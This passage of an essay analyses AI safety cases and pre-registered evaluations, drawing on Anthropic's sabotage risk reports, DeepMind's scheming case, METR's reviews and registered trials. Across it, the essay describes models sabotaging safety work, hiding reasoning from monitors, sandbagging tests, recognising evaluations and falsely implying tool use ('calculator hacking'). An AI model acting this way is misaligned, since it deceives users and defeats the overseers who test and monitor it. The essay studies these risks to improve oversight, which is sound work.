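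Established industries reduce this problem by starting safety cases early. Britain's nuclear industry has used safety cases since 1965. Engineers begin the case when they begin the design and update it until the system goes out of use, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). AI developers have mostly written safety cases about finished systems.

### Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage

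Anthropic (2025) published its *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4 in October 2025, five months after releasing the model. The company defined sabotage as misaligned actions that a model takes by itself and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It excluded deliberate misuse by people and milder misalignment such as flattering users.

Anthropic made three general claims about Opus 4:

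- It is unreliable at very complex tasks, especially those that need more than tens of minutes of independent work.
- It cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks, even when told to.
- It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one interaction to the next.

Anthropic did not think these claims were enough by themselves, so it also examined nine pathways to catastrophe. These include undermining safety research, helping later misaligned models, leaking the developer's secrets, operating outside the developer's control, and interfering with other AI companies or governments. For each pathway, Anthropic considered how much the model's limited abilities, its apparent lack of motive, and the chance of detection reduced the risk.

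Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Opus 4 concluded that the overall risk was "very low but not negligible", but gave no probability because the company's staff could not agree on one. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) explain in the accompanying post, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, that they avoided the term "safety case" because it might imply that they had shown the risk to be below a predetermined level. The report therefore had no acceptance criterion. It was also a practice exercise, since Opus 4 had not reached the threshold at which Anthropic's policy would have required such an argument.

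The report is more specific about when its conclusion would stop applying. Anthropic listed 13 assumptions, each with an example of something that would cast doubt on it. The table gives five of these assumptions.

| Assumption | What would cast doubt on it |
|---|---|
| The alignment audit can find dangerous goals. | Researchers show that a model could get past the whole audit and still carry out one of the nine kinds of sabotage. |
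| The tests can detect an ability to deceive. | A new method lets a model fail less than half as often as Opus 4 on any of the sabotage tests. |
| New models have no abilities that would defeat the audit. | A model's reasoning improves by at least three months' progress at the early-2025 pace. |
| Progress is gradual. | A model goes through at least five times as many rounds of reinforcement learning as the last model covered. |
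| No major government relies heavily on Claude for important decisions. | Credible reports say that a government using Claude relies on any language model in this way. |

Unlike the rest of the report, this list sets out in advance conditions that later models could fail. Anthropic decided that Opus 4.1 met them but that Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not, so the report's conclusion did not cover the company's newest models when it was published.

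### What the reviewers endorsed and doubted

An internal team that stress-tests Anthropic's alignment work and the nonprofit METR reviewed the pilot with access to unpublished evidence. In the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Bowman (2025) says that the internal team disagreed with some of the framing but accepted the conclusion.

METR also agreed that the risk was very low, but its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) raises three significant doubts. A model might hide bad goals without writing any reasoning about them, especially if training had discouraged it from revealing such reasoning. It might also recognise a test without mentioning it, which would weaken the audit behind Anthropic's third claim. Finally, Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage.

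METR still accepted the conclusion, partly because Opus 4 had such limited abilities. That reason gets weaker with every more capable model.

Early in the review, METR asked Anthropic to confirm each item on a checklist of ten assumptions it wanted to rely on. The list covered whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning, which could teach the model to hide things. Anthropic first replied that any such pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The outside engineer's question about the bridge's bearings likewise prompted a check.

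METR planned to check the written answers against interviews with employees, but it had interviewed only one employee by the time it published. It also could not publish Anthropic's answers to the checklist.

METR also wanted Anthropic to specify which evidence would change the conclusion if it turned out differently, and recommended that the company make more predictions about its models' performance. Anthropic could do both before testing begins.

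### How the later reports changed

A few weeks after the pilot, Anthropic committed to writing similar reports for all future models that advance the frontier, according to Bowman. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, leads with the claim, as METR (2026) restates it, that any model Anthropic trains by its current methods in the near future is relatively unlikely to have coherent dangerous goals. The pilot's first claim, that the model was unreliable on complex tasks, is now one of the reasons for thinking that the model could not undermine its alignment assessment. The argument thus depends less on limits to the model's capabilities and more on the model being unlikely to have dangerous goals, which is harder to test.

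Anthropic also broadened its reports, adding the risks of automated research in a second report that February and chemical and biological weapons by August.

Anthropic has continued to revise its reports after publishing them. METR (2026) reviewed both the public version of the Opus 4.6 report and a revision from 3 March, and expected the company to publish a version close to the revision. In April, Anthropic (2026) corrected its report on Claude Mythos Preview three days after the date on its cover, to clarify that testers had attacked one key component of a monitoring system, not the whole system. A dated list of changes lets readers see such corrections.

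The conclusions are harder to compare from one report to the next. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) changed the alignment risk in a system card's summary from "low" to "very low" to match a later section. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes situations to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic deserves credit for making an unwelcome change. But the pilot gave no probability for "very low", so readers cannot tell how much higher "low" is.

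Anthropic's central claim in its August report, the newest in the series, is that its models are unlikely to be able to undermine oversight in secret. Several other claims depend on this one because they rely on the lack of observed sabotage as evidence that sabotage is rare. METR had questioned a version of this assumption in 2025. Models have improved in the meantime. An internal model scored 62.8 per cent on a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3 per cent for Mythos 5, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

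Access for outside investigators has improved too. In some of the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but had mistakenly connected it to the real internet. Anthropic has since agreed to let METR investigate these incidents for eight weeks, with access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information.

### Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini cannot scheme

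Google DeepMind's 2025 safety case concerns scheming by Gemini 2.5 Pro when people use it inside the company. The best outside analysis is by Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They describe an argument with two steps:

1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled people and have at least basic situational awareness, meaning an understanding of what it is and what situation it is in.
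2. In tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro did not show enough of these abilities.

If the first step is right and severe harm requires both stealth and awareness, the lack of either ability is enough to rule it out, so the developer's conclusion can hold even if one set of tests is wrong. Neither set would establish that a model is safe if it could cause severe harm without much stealth or awareness.

Six reviewers spent about four person-months assessing the case with a method called Assurance 2.0. Robin Bloomfield, one of the method's two inventors, co-wrote the review. Reviewers using it separate the claims, arguments and evidence and look for "defeaters", which are reasons a step might fail. A case succeeds only if no credible doubt remains that could change the decision. The reviewers also wrote counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case does not justify its conclusion.

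Barrett and colleagues concentrated on the first step, where Google DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so an AI under similar oversight would need similar skill. They found little evidence for this beyond intuition and offered two counterexamples, neither of which required stealth. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers.

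Both events were accidents, so they do not settle how easily a model could cause harm on purpose without being caught. Knight Capital's loss was also below the reviewers' monetary threshold for severe harm, which was $1 billion. The CrowdStrike update is the better example because it cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. It shows that one bad change can get through ordinary controls and do enormous damage before anyone can react.

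The reviewers found other assumptions that Google DeepMind had not justified. The argument assumes that overseeing an AI is much like overseeing an employee, although an AI can work faster than people and produce more than they can read, and many copies can make the same mistake. It also assumes that the model did not deliberately underperform on the tests, and that weak test results mean weak abilities in real use. Barrett and colleagues thought the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini lacked the stealth of top humans on those tasks, but only weakly supported the same claim about real use.

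They also lacked information that they would expect in a safety case for a reactor or an aircraft.

| What the reviewers could not establish | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Whether the case influenced a decision to deploy the model | A research exercise needs less rigour than a deployment decision. |
| What counts as "severe harm" | Nobody can check a claim about a harm without knowing how large it has to be. |
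| Whether the assessed system includes tools, memory and safeguards | Tools and memory can give a model abilities that it lacks alone. |
| Whether internal use means Google DeepMind or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees | Access to Search or Android would greatly increase the possible harm. |
| Which hazards the developer analysed, and how | Reviewers cannot otherwise tell what it overlooked. |
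| What would make the case invalid | The company is trying to improve some of the abilities whose absence the case depends on. |

Anthropic had answered the last question in its pilot with the list of conditions for later models.

Barrett and colleagues judged the safety case by the standard for a deployment decision, which may be stricter than its authors intended. They had little contact with Google DeepMind, and a short reply from the company might have settled some of these points. They praised the case's unusually clear structure and the company's decision to publish the tests. Other developers have published much less for reviewers to assess.

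### The safety engineers' criticism

Many of these gaps come from starting the analysis late. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes eight steps that engineers of critical systems follow. They describe the environment, decide what the system must do, look for hazards, set safety requirements and check that those requirements address every hazard. Then they specify the design, build and verify it, and assemble the safety case. The process is iterative because a fix can create a new hazard. For example, a fire suppression system in an aircraft's electronics bay can itself fail.

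According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure to verify that the system met its safety requirements. They attribute the accidents to requirements that did not deal properly with a hazard, such as the faulty sensor on the 737 MAX. If AI fails in the same way, better tests of the finished model will not help much with a hazard that nobody listed. Yet even a proposal for AI with mathematical guarantees explicitly covered only three of the eight steps, which did not include hazard analysis.

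Feakins and colleagues argue that AI developers use the term "safety case" without adopting enough of the practice behind it. Aircraft engineers consider an engine safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, and tests are only part of the evidence. AI developers tend to argue that a finished model is safe because they tested it and found nothing wrong. By then it is too late to choose different training data or a design whose reasoning is easier to read. The developer can still add safeguards, retrain the model or hold it back, but each of these costs more than an early change would have.

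A late safety case can also become what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document that people write to confirm a decision they have already made. Its writers know which conclusion the company wants, so they may stop looking for problems once the argument seems complete. To counter this, Barrett and colleagues set out to show that the system was unsafe. By choosing the term "risk report", Anthropic left its staff freer to reach an unwelcome conclusion, but in the report's introduction they still set out to argue that its models "do not pose a significant risk".

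The engineers admit that their methods don't transfer easily to AI. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know where people will use it, so companies that build products on the model would have to do much of the hazard analysis. Feakins and colleagues expect many quantitative methods to work poorly on such models. Their example of a better safety case draws its evidence from published research on different systems, so it shows how to lay out the argument but doesn't establish that any particular model is safe.

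### Learning from the drafting

Anthropic's staff reply that writing the case improved their understanding of the threats. They had planned to make three largely separate arguments: that the model was too weak to cause a catastrophe, that it was not disposed to cause one, and that the company would stop any attempt. Bowman says none of these quite worked for current models. Without monitoring, models could already do "a lot of quite scary things". The team could not rule out rare lapses in a model's behaviour, and no leading developer had all the infrastructure needed to make the third argument convincing.

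The team instead listed the pathways and kept refining the list. Most of the work was finding out what would happen if a model did something strange, which involved talking to hundreds of people over about six months. They discovered, for example, that a file permissions problem that nobody had been tracking mattered to two or three of the pathways. Bowman and colleagues report that the exercise also led Anthropic to change how it trains models, so that their written reasoning is more faithful and easier to monitor.

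This is a good answer to the charge of paper safety, since people who only wanted sign-off would not have looked into file permissions. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about timing, because customers were using Opus 4 while the team worked out what could go wrong, and so much of the benefit went to later models.

Revising the list while writing the argument also makes it harder to judge what the list leaves out. In the pilot, Anthropic said that leaks meant to harm the developer were the pathway it could least rule out. The August 2026 report lists eight pathways and no longer includes these leaks. Anthropic may have had a good reason to drop them, because it had also described them as the furthest removed from direct catastrophe. But readers should be able to see and question the removal of the pathway where Anthropic's argument had been weakest.

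### Depositing the claims before the tests

In one test of Opus 4, the model had to complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. It was easier to catch than its predecessor when its extended reasoning was on, because it kept mentioning the side task, but it did better than its predecessor overall when extended reasoning was off. Anthropic judged afterwards that the performance was "low enough" to support its claim about hiding. If Anthropic had registered its claims and the results needed to support them before testing, for example that the model must escape notice in no more than 5 of 100 attempts, anyone could have compared the result with the limit. If the model had then exceeded the limit, Anthropic would have had to narrow the claim or explain why it still held.

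The team could still have abandoned its plan to make three separate arguments. It would have reported the change as a deviation, with the reason Bowman gives, and readers would have learned that the original argument had failed.

The main benefit for Google DeepMind would have been earlier criticism. If it had published the assumption about stealth before designing the tests, someone could have mentioned CrowdStrike while the company could still narrow its claim or add tests of less subtle sabotage. The reviewers instead raised the point in April 2026, after the company had built the whole case on the assumption.

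An early deposit would not supply the missing theory that connects a test to real use, or resolve Buhl and colleagues' worry about very specific commitments. But Anthropic has already set some limits in the pilot's conditions for later models, even though its staff could not agree on a probability of catastrophe.

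## Pre-registering AI safety evaluations

A written procedure already exists for pre-registering the claims and pass marks of an AI safety test. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues (2026) present what they believe is the first step-by-step protocol for evaluating AI systems of any kind. They based it on a data-mining standard from the late 1990s and added pre-registration, borrowed from medicine and psychology.

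### The PREP-Eval protocol

PREP-Eval has six phases, and evaluators register their plan at the end of the third, before they collect any data. Carro and colleagues illustrate the protocol with six use cases. One is a customer-service agent built on a language model, and they work through that case as far as registration. The right-hand column below shows all six phases for an invented agent of that kind, which decides refunds for a shop.

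| Phase | What the evaluators do | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Goals and objectives | State the purpose, what they will measure and what counts as success | The shop wants to stop checking the agent's decisions. It needs 95% confidence that fewer than 2% are wrong. |
| 2. Evaluation design | Choose and justify the test methods and the analysis | Two clerks work out the right refund for 1,000 past requests, drawn at random. |
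| 3. Project plan | Set a timetable, ask for comments and deposit the plan in a time-stamped repository | The team deposits its plan on 1 March. |
| 4. Data collection | Run a pilot, then the full test | In the pilot, some replies are blank. The team decides to count these as errors and records the change. |
| 5. Data analysis | Do the planned analysis and look into anything unexpected | The agent gets 12 requests wrong, so the true rate is probably below 1.95%. Nine of the 12 involve gift cards. |
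| 6. Conclusions and review | Write the report, explain every deviation and file it with the original plan | The report discloses the rule on blank replies and labels the gift-card finding as exploratory. |

Evaluators may return to an earlier phase when needed, but the original plan stays on record, as in a trial registry. Teams that expect many changes can also keep the plan in a version-control system, which dates each revision. Evaluators can make the deposited plan public or show it only to a review board or another trusted party.

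Five of the six use cases apply the protocol retroactively to existing studies, and the sixth is hypothetical. The cases therefore show what a plan would contain, but not whether a team with a deadline would stick to it. Carro and colleagues also do not say how to decide whether a system is good enough to release. They point out that a 1 per cent error rate may be fine for software that sorts pictures and catastrophic for a self-driving car.

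### Ten assumptions behind a safety test

A team can follow all six phases and still run a test that provides little evidence about danger. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, list ten assumptions that developers make when they treat a model's failure on a test as evidence of safety. Three concern the model under test. The other seven concern later models, whose dangerous abilities developers try to anticipate by watching for precursor abilities, which are weaker and expected to appear first.

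| Model | Assumption | Can developers justify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Current | Evaluators have considered every way the model could cause harm. | Perhaps for misuse by people. An AI acting by itself may find ways that nobody considered. |
| Current | A model that fails the test task could not do the dangerous task. | Perhaps for misuse. It is unclear how for an AI acting by itself. |
| Current | Evaluators have brought out the model's full abilities. | Perhaps for misuse. A model acting by itself might underperform on purpose. |
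| Future | Evaluators have considered every way the next models could cause harm. | Not yet for misuse, and not feasibly for AI acting by itself. |
| Future | The test tasks measure the precursor abilities well. | The same difficulties as for current models |
| Future | The dangerous abilities cannot appear without the precursors. | Not rigorously at present |
| Future | Evaluators have fully brought out the precursor abilities. | The same difficulties as for current models |
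| Future | Developers will need enough extra computing power to get from precursor to danger that tests can catch the precursor first. | No, because nobody can predict the size of this gap. |
| Future | Evaluators are tracking everything that makes models more capable. | Perhaps, if developers have to report it honestly. |
| Future | Forecasts based on the tests are accurate enough. | Not without a track record, which did not exist in 2024. |

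Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish and justify such a list of assumptions, with outside experts reviewing the justifications. They would also halt development of high-risk systems whose developers cannot justify the assumptions. By their own assessment, that rule would stop such development now, so developers will resist it. Publishing the list is a much smaller step, even for a developer that must admit some assumptions are weak.

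### What STREAM requires in a report

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. After consulting 23 experts, including some from AI companies, they settled on 28 criteria in six groups:

- **Threat:** who might misuse the model and how, which scores would suggest that a dangerous ability is present or absent, and a sample question
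- **Test and grading:** the number and type of questions, who wrote the marking scheme, and how well the graders agreed
- **Elicitation:** which version of the model the evaluators tested, which safeguards were on, and how they tried to bring out its full ability
- **Performance:** the scores, their uncertainty and the results under other conditions
- **Baseline:** how well people do on the same test, or why there is no human comparison and what replaces it
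- **Interpretation:** the conclusion, what evidence would have changed it, how performance may soon improve, how long staff had to consider the results before release, and any disagreements

Under the first heading, developers must say whether they decided which scores would be significant before or after running the test. Under the last, they must say whether they registered, publicly or with a credible third party, what evidence would have changed their conclusion. McCaslin and colleagues give a model answer in which a developer sends its conditions for changing its conclusion to British and American government institutes before testing. One condition is that the AI raises novices' success rate by at least 30 percentage points.

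STREAM grades only disclosure, so a developer that registered nothing can still get full marks on that criterion by saying so. Readers at least learn how much to discount the conclusion. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), another reporting scheme, includes a check on an earlier step, whether evaluators publicly registered a test's design before building it.

### How little outsiders can rerun

Most published safety claims fall well short of STREAM. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais et al., 2026) describes an "evidential inversion", in which the claims with the most serious consequences are often the hardest to reproduce. A typical image-recognition result comes with code, a trained model and a fixed test set, so anyone can rerun it, whereas developers usually report a safety score only as a summary figure. When a developer reports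 that outside testers found that its model gave no significant help with weapons, it almost never publishes the test protocol or the reason for its threshold.

The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index gave AI developers an average score of 40 out of 100. No major developer adequately disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data. Even for Claude Mythos Preview, which has been described as the most cooperative case so far, Anthropic redacted key sections of its risk report, and outsiders could not reproduce the safety claims.

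The index measures general openness, and the ranking of claims by reproducibility is the researchers' own judgement rather than a count. The pattern is still plausible, because developers have the strongest reasons to keep the most dangerous tests secret. Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest that reviewers see sensitive material in confidence, and that a claim no outsider can review should not count as support for a release. A dated plan is one of the few things outsiders can check when they cannot rerun a test.

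### A registered trial with 153 novices

The most thorough registered study so far examined whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work that someone could misuse. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people eight weeks to attempt tasks that model building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. A statistician randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had the internet without AI. The people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

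The registered primary outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The team expected 18.8 per cent of people to manage this without AI and 40.4 per cent with it, and calculated from these figures that it needed about 150 participants. Only 5 people succeeded without AI (6.6 per cent) and 4 with it (5.2 per cent).

Without a registered outcome, the team could have presented a different result as its main finding. Among people who attended nearly every session, 79.7 per cent of the AI group completed the cell-growing task, compared with 62.5 per cent of the others, a statistically significant difference. Hong and colleagues reported this as a supporting result. They also pooled all the tasks in an analysis they labelled post hoc, meaning they thought of it after seeing the data. It suggested that AI makes success on a typical task about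 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The team disclosed two departures from its plan. After the trial, it cut the amount of virus required for success to a fifth of the original amount, because it had given participants only small volumes of DNA. It also switched to a statistical test suited to small numbers of successes. It made both changes before learning which participants had been in which group.

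The result is weak evidence of safety. So few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate, and models have improved a great deal since mid-2025. Even so, the trial was much larger than two earlier laboratory trials, which had 8 and 10 participants, according to the comparison of such studies in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026).

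Sample size matters more here than in most drug trials. Unlike a drug company, an AI developer that wants to release a model hopes to find no difference between the groups, and a small trial makes that result more likely. The developer therefore needs to register the smallest effect that would worry it and recruit enough people to detect an effect of that size.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial of only 20 novices that influenced a release decision. Ten used Reflection's new model, Beam, to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, and ten used an existing Chinese model, Kimi K3. The company found no significant difference and concluded that neither model materially helps novices, though it acknowledged that the estimates were uncertain. In a trial of this size with a yes-or-no outcome, if nobody in one group succeeded, at least four in the other would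 have to succeed for the difference to be significant. Comparing two AI models also cannot show by itself how much either helps compared with no AI.

### OpenAI's registered forecasts

OpenAI staff have registered predictions about one of the company's own models. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in ChatGPT. They took conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message and had GPT-5.4 write the next reply. Another model then counted the bad replies in 20 categories, such as deceiving the user about tool use.

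They registered three hypotheses. The first was that their forecasts would beat the assumption that each rate would match the previous model's. The second was that the forecasts would beat estimates from OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. Each figure below is the chance of a result at least that favourable if the forecasts were no better than the alternative, and a figure under 0.05 counts as significant.

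| Version of the analysis | Against "no change" | Against difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March 2026, before the release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, after the release but before the team saw the outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final, with errors corrected after the team saw the outcomes | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The forecasts never convincingly beat a prediction of "no change". They beat the difficult prompts only after the team improved its method following the release. The team then found a mistake that had made the difficult prompts look worse than they were, and correcting it weakened the result. Williams and colleagues say readers should no longer treat the second hypothesis as confirmed. If they had published only the April version, it would have looked like a clear success.

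The third hypothesis was that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about 1 in 35,000 replies. The team sampled about 700,000 replies and assumed that its audit would detect any behaviour that appeared at least 10 times. A behaviour at the threshold rate would appear about 20 times on average, and fewer than 10 times in only 0.5 per cent of samples. If there were at most ten such behaviours, the chance of missing at least one was therefore no more than 5 per cent. The audit found no new kinds of misaligned behaviour.

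This is a good acceptance criterion because it specifies in advance how much finding nothing can prove, but it cannot rule out rare disasters. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not show up in a sample of 1 million. None of the three hypotheses set a rate of misbehaviour at which OpenAI would have held GPT-5.4 back.

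Other researchers have registered safety benchmarks. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) used 62,808 results from six models to test whether the software that turns a model into an agent makes it less safe. Two designs made almost no difference, while a third, which splits up the task, lowered the share of safe answers by 7.3 percentage points. Gringras disclosed that earlier exploratory tests had suggested the registered hypotheses, so their confirmation is weaker evidence. *IatroBench* (2026), which measures how often models leave out medical information, includes a table comparing each registered test with the one the researchers ran. They had planned to exclude empty replies but scored them as serious omissions. Under the original rule, GPT-5.2 would not have met the criterion that the other five models met.

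### Leaks and sealed plans

Evaluators have good reasons not to publish a test plan in full. Companies train models on text from the web, so a published plan can end up in the training data and help a model recognise the test. A detailed plan for testing whether a model can help build weapons might also help someone who wants to build one. And a developer that knows the questions and the pass mark can train its model to pass without making it safer.

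A team can prove that it wrote a plan by a certain date without revealing the contents. It runs the file through a hash function, a program that turns any file into a short string of characters. Changing one comma produces a different string, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the string. The team publishes the string with a reliable date and releases the file after the test, so that anyone can run the function again and compare the results. *Masked Erosion* (2026), a study of AI agents that modify themselves, hashed its predictions and analysis code before each round and later published a verdict on every prediction. Of the 177 predictions, 113 held.

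A team could still seal ten plans with ten different pass marks and open only the one that suits its results. To prevent this, a registry would have to list every sealed plan and set a deadline for opening it. As with the bridge test, someone who can object also has to see the plan beforehand, even if only in confidence. McCaslin and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for reports, in which developers may leave out dangerous details if an independent body confirms that it has seen them.

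Keeping an evaluation plan secret from the public does not stop a developer from training its model to pass its own test. To prevent that, the people who train the model must not see the test questions, and the simplest way to ensure this is to have an outside evaluator write and keep them.

### Surprises and short schedules

Safety researchers often find new problems by exploring without a hypothesis. GPT-5.1, for example, sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. OpenAI calls this calculator hacking, and nobody had thought to test for it before. Once researchers find a problem in one model, they can register it as an outcome to measure in the next. Calculator hacking was one of the 20 categories in the GPT-5.4 forecasts. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual figure was 35.2, their largest error in any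 category.

Carro and colleagues answer that registration leaves people free to explore and only shows which results came from planned tests. Because experiments on AI are so easy to repeat, the template in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) also requires researchers to report how many prompts and models they tried before registering. If they tried fifteen wordings and registered the one that gave the answer they expected, the test is weak even though the plan predates the final experiment.

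Lack of time is a harder problem. McCaslin and colleagues report that staff have sometimes had only hours or days to interpret results before a release, and Carro and colleagues concede that PREP-Eval does not suit very short timelines. Developers could do most of the work in advance by registering a standing protocol that sets the tests, the pass marks and the kinds of model covered, and then apply it to each new model.

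Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, applied preregistration to research that uses language models to classify data. They collected settings that produced false results with existing models. Researchers cannot easily tune a test to a model that does not exist yet, so in March 2026 they registered a plan to repeat the experiment on the first suitable model released afterwards, Grok 4.20. Six of the seven settings that had produced a false result on the previous model did not produce one on the new model.

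A developer could still tune its next model to a protocol it already knows, so each model would need fresh questions. The protocol would also need to state when it lapses, for example when a model gains new tools. Anthropic's sabotage pilot has similar conditions for later models. Planning ahead may also save time. According to Carro and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute has said it uses pre-registration to speed up its evaluations.

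## What the three practices depend on that AI alignment lacks

Pre-registration stops a developer from changing the pass mark, but a pass is of little use unless it is good evidence of how the AI will behave afterwards. Engineers and doctors can usually rely on test results to predict later performance, for reasons that mostly do not apply to advanced AI.

### Achiam and Byrnes on engineering practice

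Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote on Twitter in 2021 that AI safety would succeed if it adopted the safety practices common in other engineering fields. He called the wholesale rejection of those practices "one of the dumbest mistakes" a group of very smart people had ever made. In 2022 he explained that he had in mind a specification, hundreds of pages long, of how an AI should behave in each area of use and how much error is acceptable.

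Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, disagrees. From 2015 to 2021 he was a physicist at an engineering firm, where colleagues worked on missile guidance systems and an instrument for the Parker Solar Probe, which flies through the sun's outer atmosphere. Byrnes (2026), *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, explains how such teams work. They work out exactly what the device has to do and in what conditions, then build models that predict its performance from the properties of its parts. When they test the device, they compare many measurements with the predictions, and a mismatch matters even if the device passes. If the deck of the repaired bridge had sagged only 10 millimetres when the engineers predicted 14, it would have met the 15-millimetre limit, but the mismatch might have led someone to find the rusted bearings.

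Byrnes then imagines an owner who wants an AI to make $250 billion the way Jeff Bezos did, by founding and running an innovative company. When Bezos started Amazon in 1994, nobody could have written him instructions for running a modern cloud computing business, because nobody had invented one. Likewise, nobody could specify what the AI should be doing on a given day, which is why it would be worth so much.

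Yet Byrnes thinks this kind of engineering is the least that advanced AI requires. The solar probe's instrument had to work the first time it entered the sun's atmosphere, and AI systems likewise have to behave well the first time they get a chance to entrench their own power irreversibly. He knows of no other way to make something work the first time in a very new situation. He suspects that the specification would have to describe an AI's motives rather than its actions, and says he does not know how to write or test such a specification. He also doubts that any AI company has the ability, culture, time or desire to do this work.

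One commenter on the essay, who broadly agrees with Byrnes, explains why others may not. Developers already write long specifications for chat models, covering requests for bioweapons, medical questions and whether the model is conscious, and they extend these documents as the models improve. People who trust present trends more than abstract arguments expect this approach to keep working.

Another commenter objects that an owner only needs to know what the AI must not do, and that the law is a good start. Byrnes had anticipated this. He argues that a clever AI that follows only the letter of a list of prohibitions will find loopholes, however long the list is. If the AI follows the spirit, the developer could replace all 300 pages with "Don't do bad things."

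That is a strong argument against expecting a long list to make an AI safe, but a weaker one against writing the list. Testers can count how often an agent sends money without approval, which they can't do with violations of "don't do bad things". A long specification might therefore help people catch a misaligned model even if it does little to align one. A third commenter recommends the methods of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, which start from the outcomes to avoid and the system states in which they could happen. For example, if lightning would destroy a device, its designers treat the device being outdoors in a thunderstorm as a state to prevent.

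### What a comparison can show when the fields differ

People often compare AI with nuclear technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons about AI from the nuclear field. Critics often reply that the two are too different because AI has uses throughout the economy, it is digital and hard to detect, private groups do much of the research, and people disagree about the risks.

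Hatz answers that a comparison can be useful without a close resemblance. It can supply concepts, make people willing to discuss more ambitious policies, or identify a successful nuclear policy that would fail for AI. For example, one of the reviewed studies, by Toby Ord, considers how Soviet spies got secrets out of the Manhattan Project and concludes that AI developers should not leave safety work until just before they have a powerful system, because key ideas would leak and rivals would be too close behind to allow much time for it. This argument depends on how well organisations keep secrets, so the differences between AI and a bomb do not affect it.

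In another study that Hatz describes, Stafford and colleagues model a technology race and find that investment in safety can increase the danger by encouraging developers to deploy immature systems sooner. If AI companies adopt engineering paperwork, a certificate that means little could have the same effect.

Much of the review concerns international agreements and rivalry between states. To judge whether a particular safety method would work for AI, it helps more to ask what the method needs than to rely on the broad differences that critics list. The three practices depend on four conditions, which reactors, aircraft and trials meet in different ways.

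| Condition | Reactors | Aircraft | Clinical trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bounded operating envelope | A known site and a list of accidents | Limits on speed, altitude and load | Rules on who may join and what dose they take |
| A model that predicts behaviour outside the tests | Cooling calculations, checked against experiments | Structural calculations, checked by bending a wing | Usually none, so future patients have to resemble those in the trial |
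| Enough data on failures | Service records for pumps and valves | Service records for parts | Results from hundreds or thousands of patients |
| A subject that does not respond to being tested | Pumps and pipes do not respond. | Parts do not, but pilots may. | Patients do, so researchers hide who gets the real treatment. |

### A bounded operating envelope

Designers can get an envelope badly wrong, as Fukushima's did, but they could express that error in metres of tsunami height. The neural networks closest to approval for aircraft are frozen and narrow, which keeps their envelopes small enough to describe. Byrnes expects an AI that runs a company to do tasks that nobody can now imagine, by methods that do not yet exist, in a world that may have changed radically. Nobody can list those conditions or draw a representative sample from them.

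A commenter suggests limiting what the AI can affect instead of what it can think about. For instance, an AI could be superhuman at mathematical proofs but able to change only the memory and disk of one computer. People could check its proofs and use them. The developer would then write the envelope for the container, stating which machines it connects to and which files the AI can alter. A container is much closer to what engineers already know how to specify, provided the AI cannot get out.

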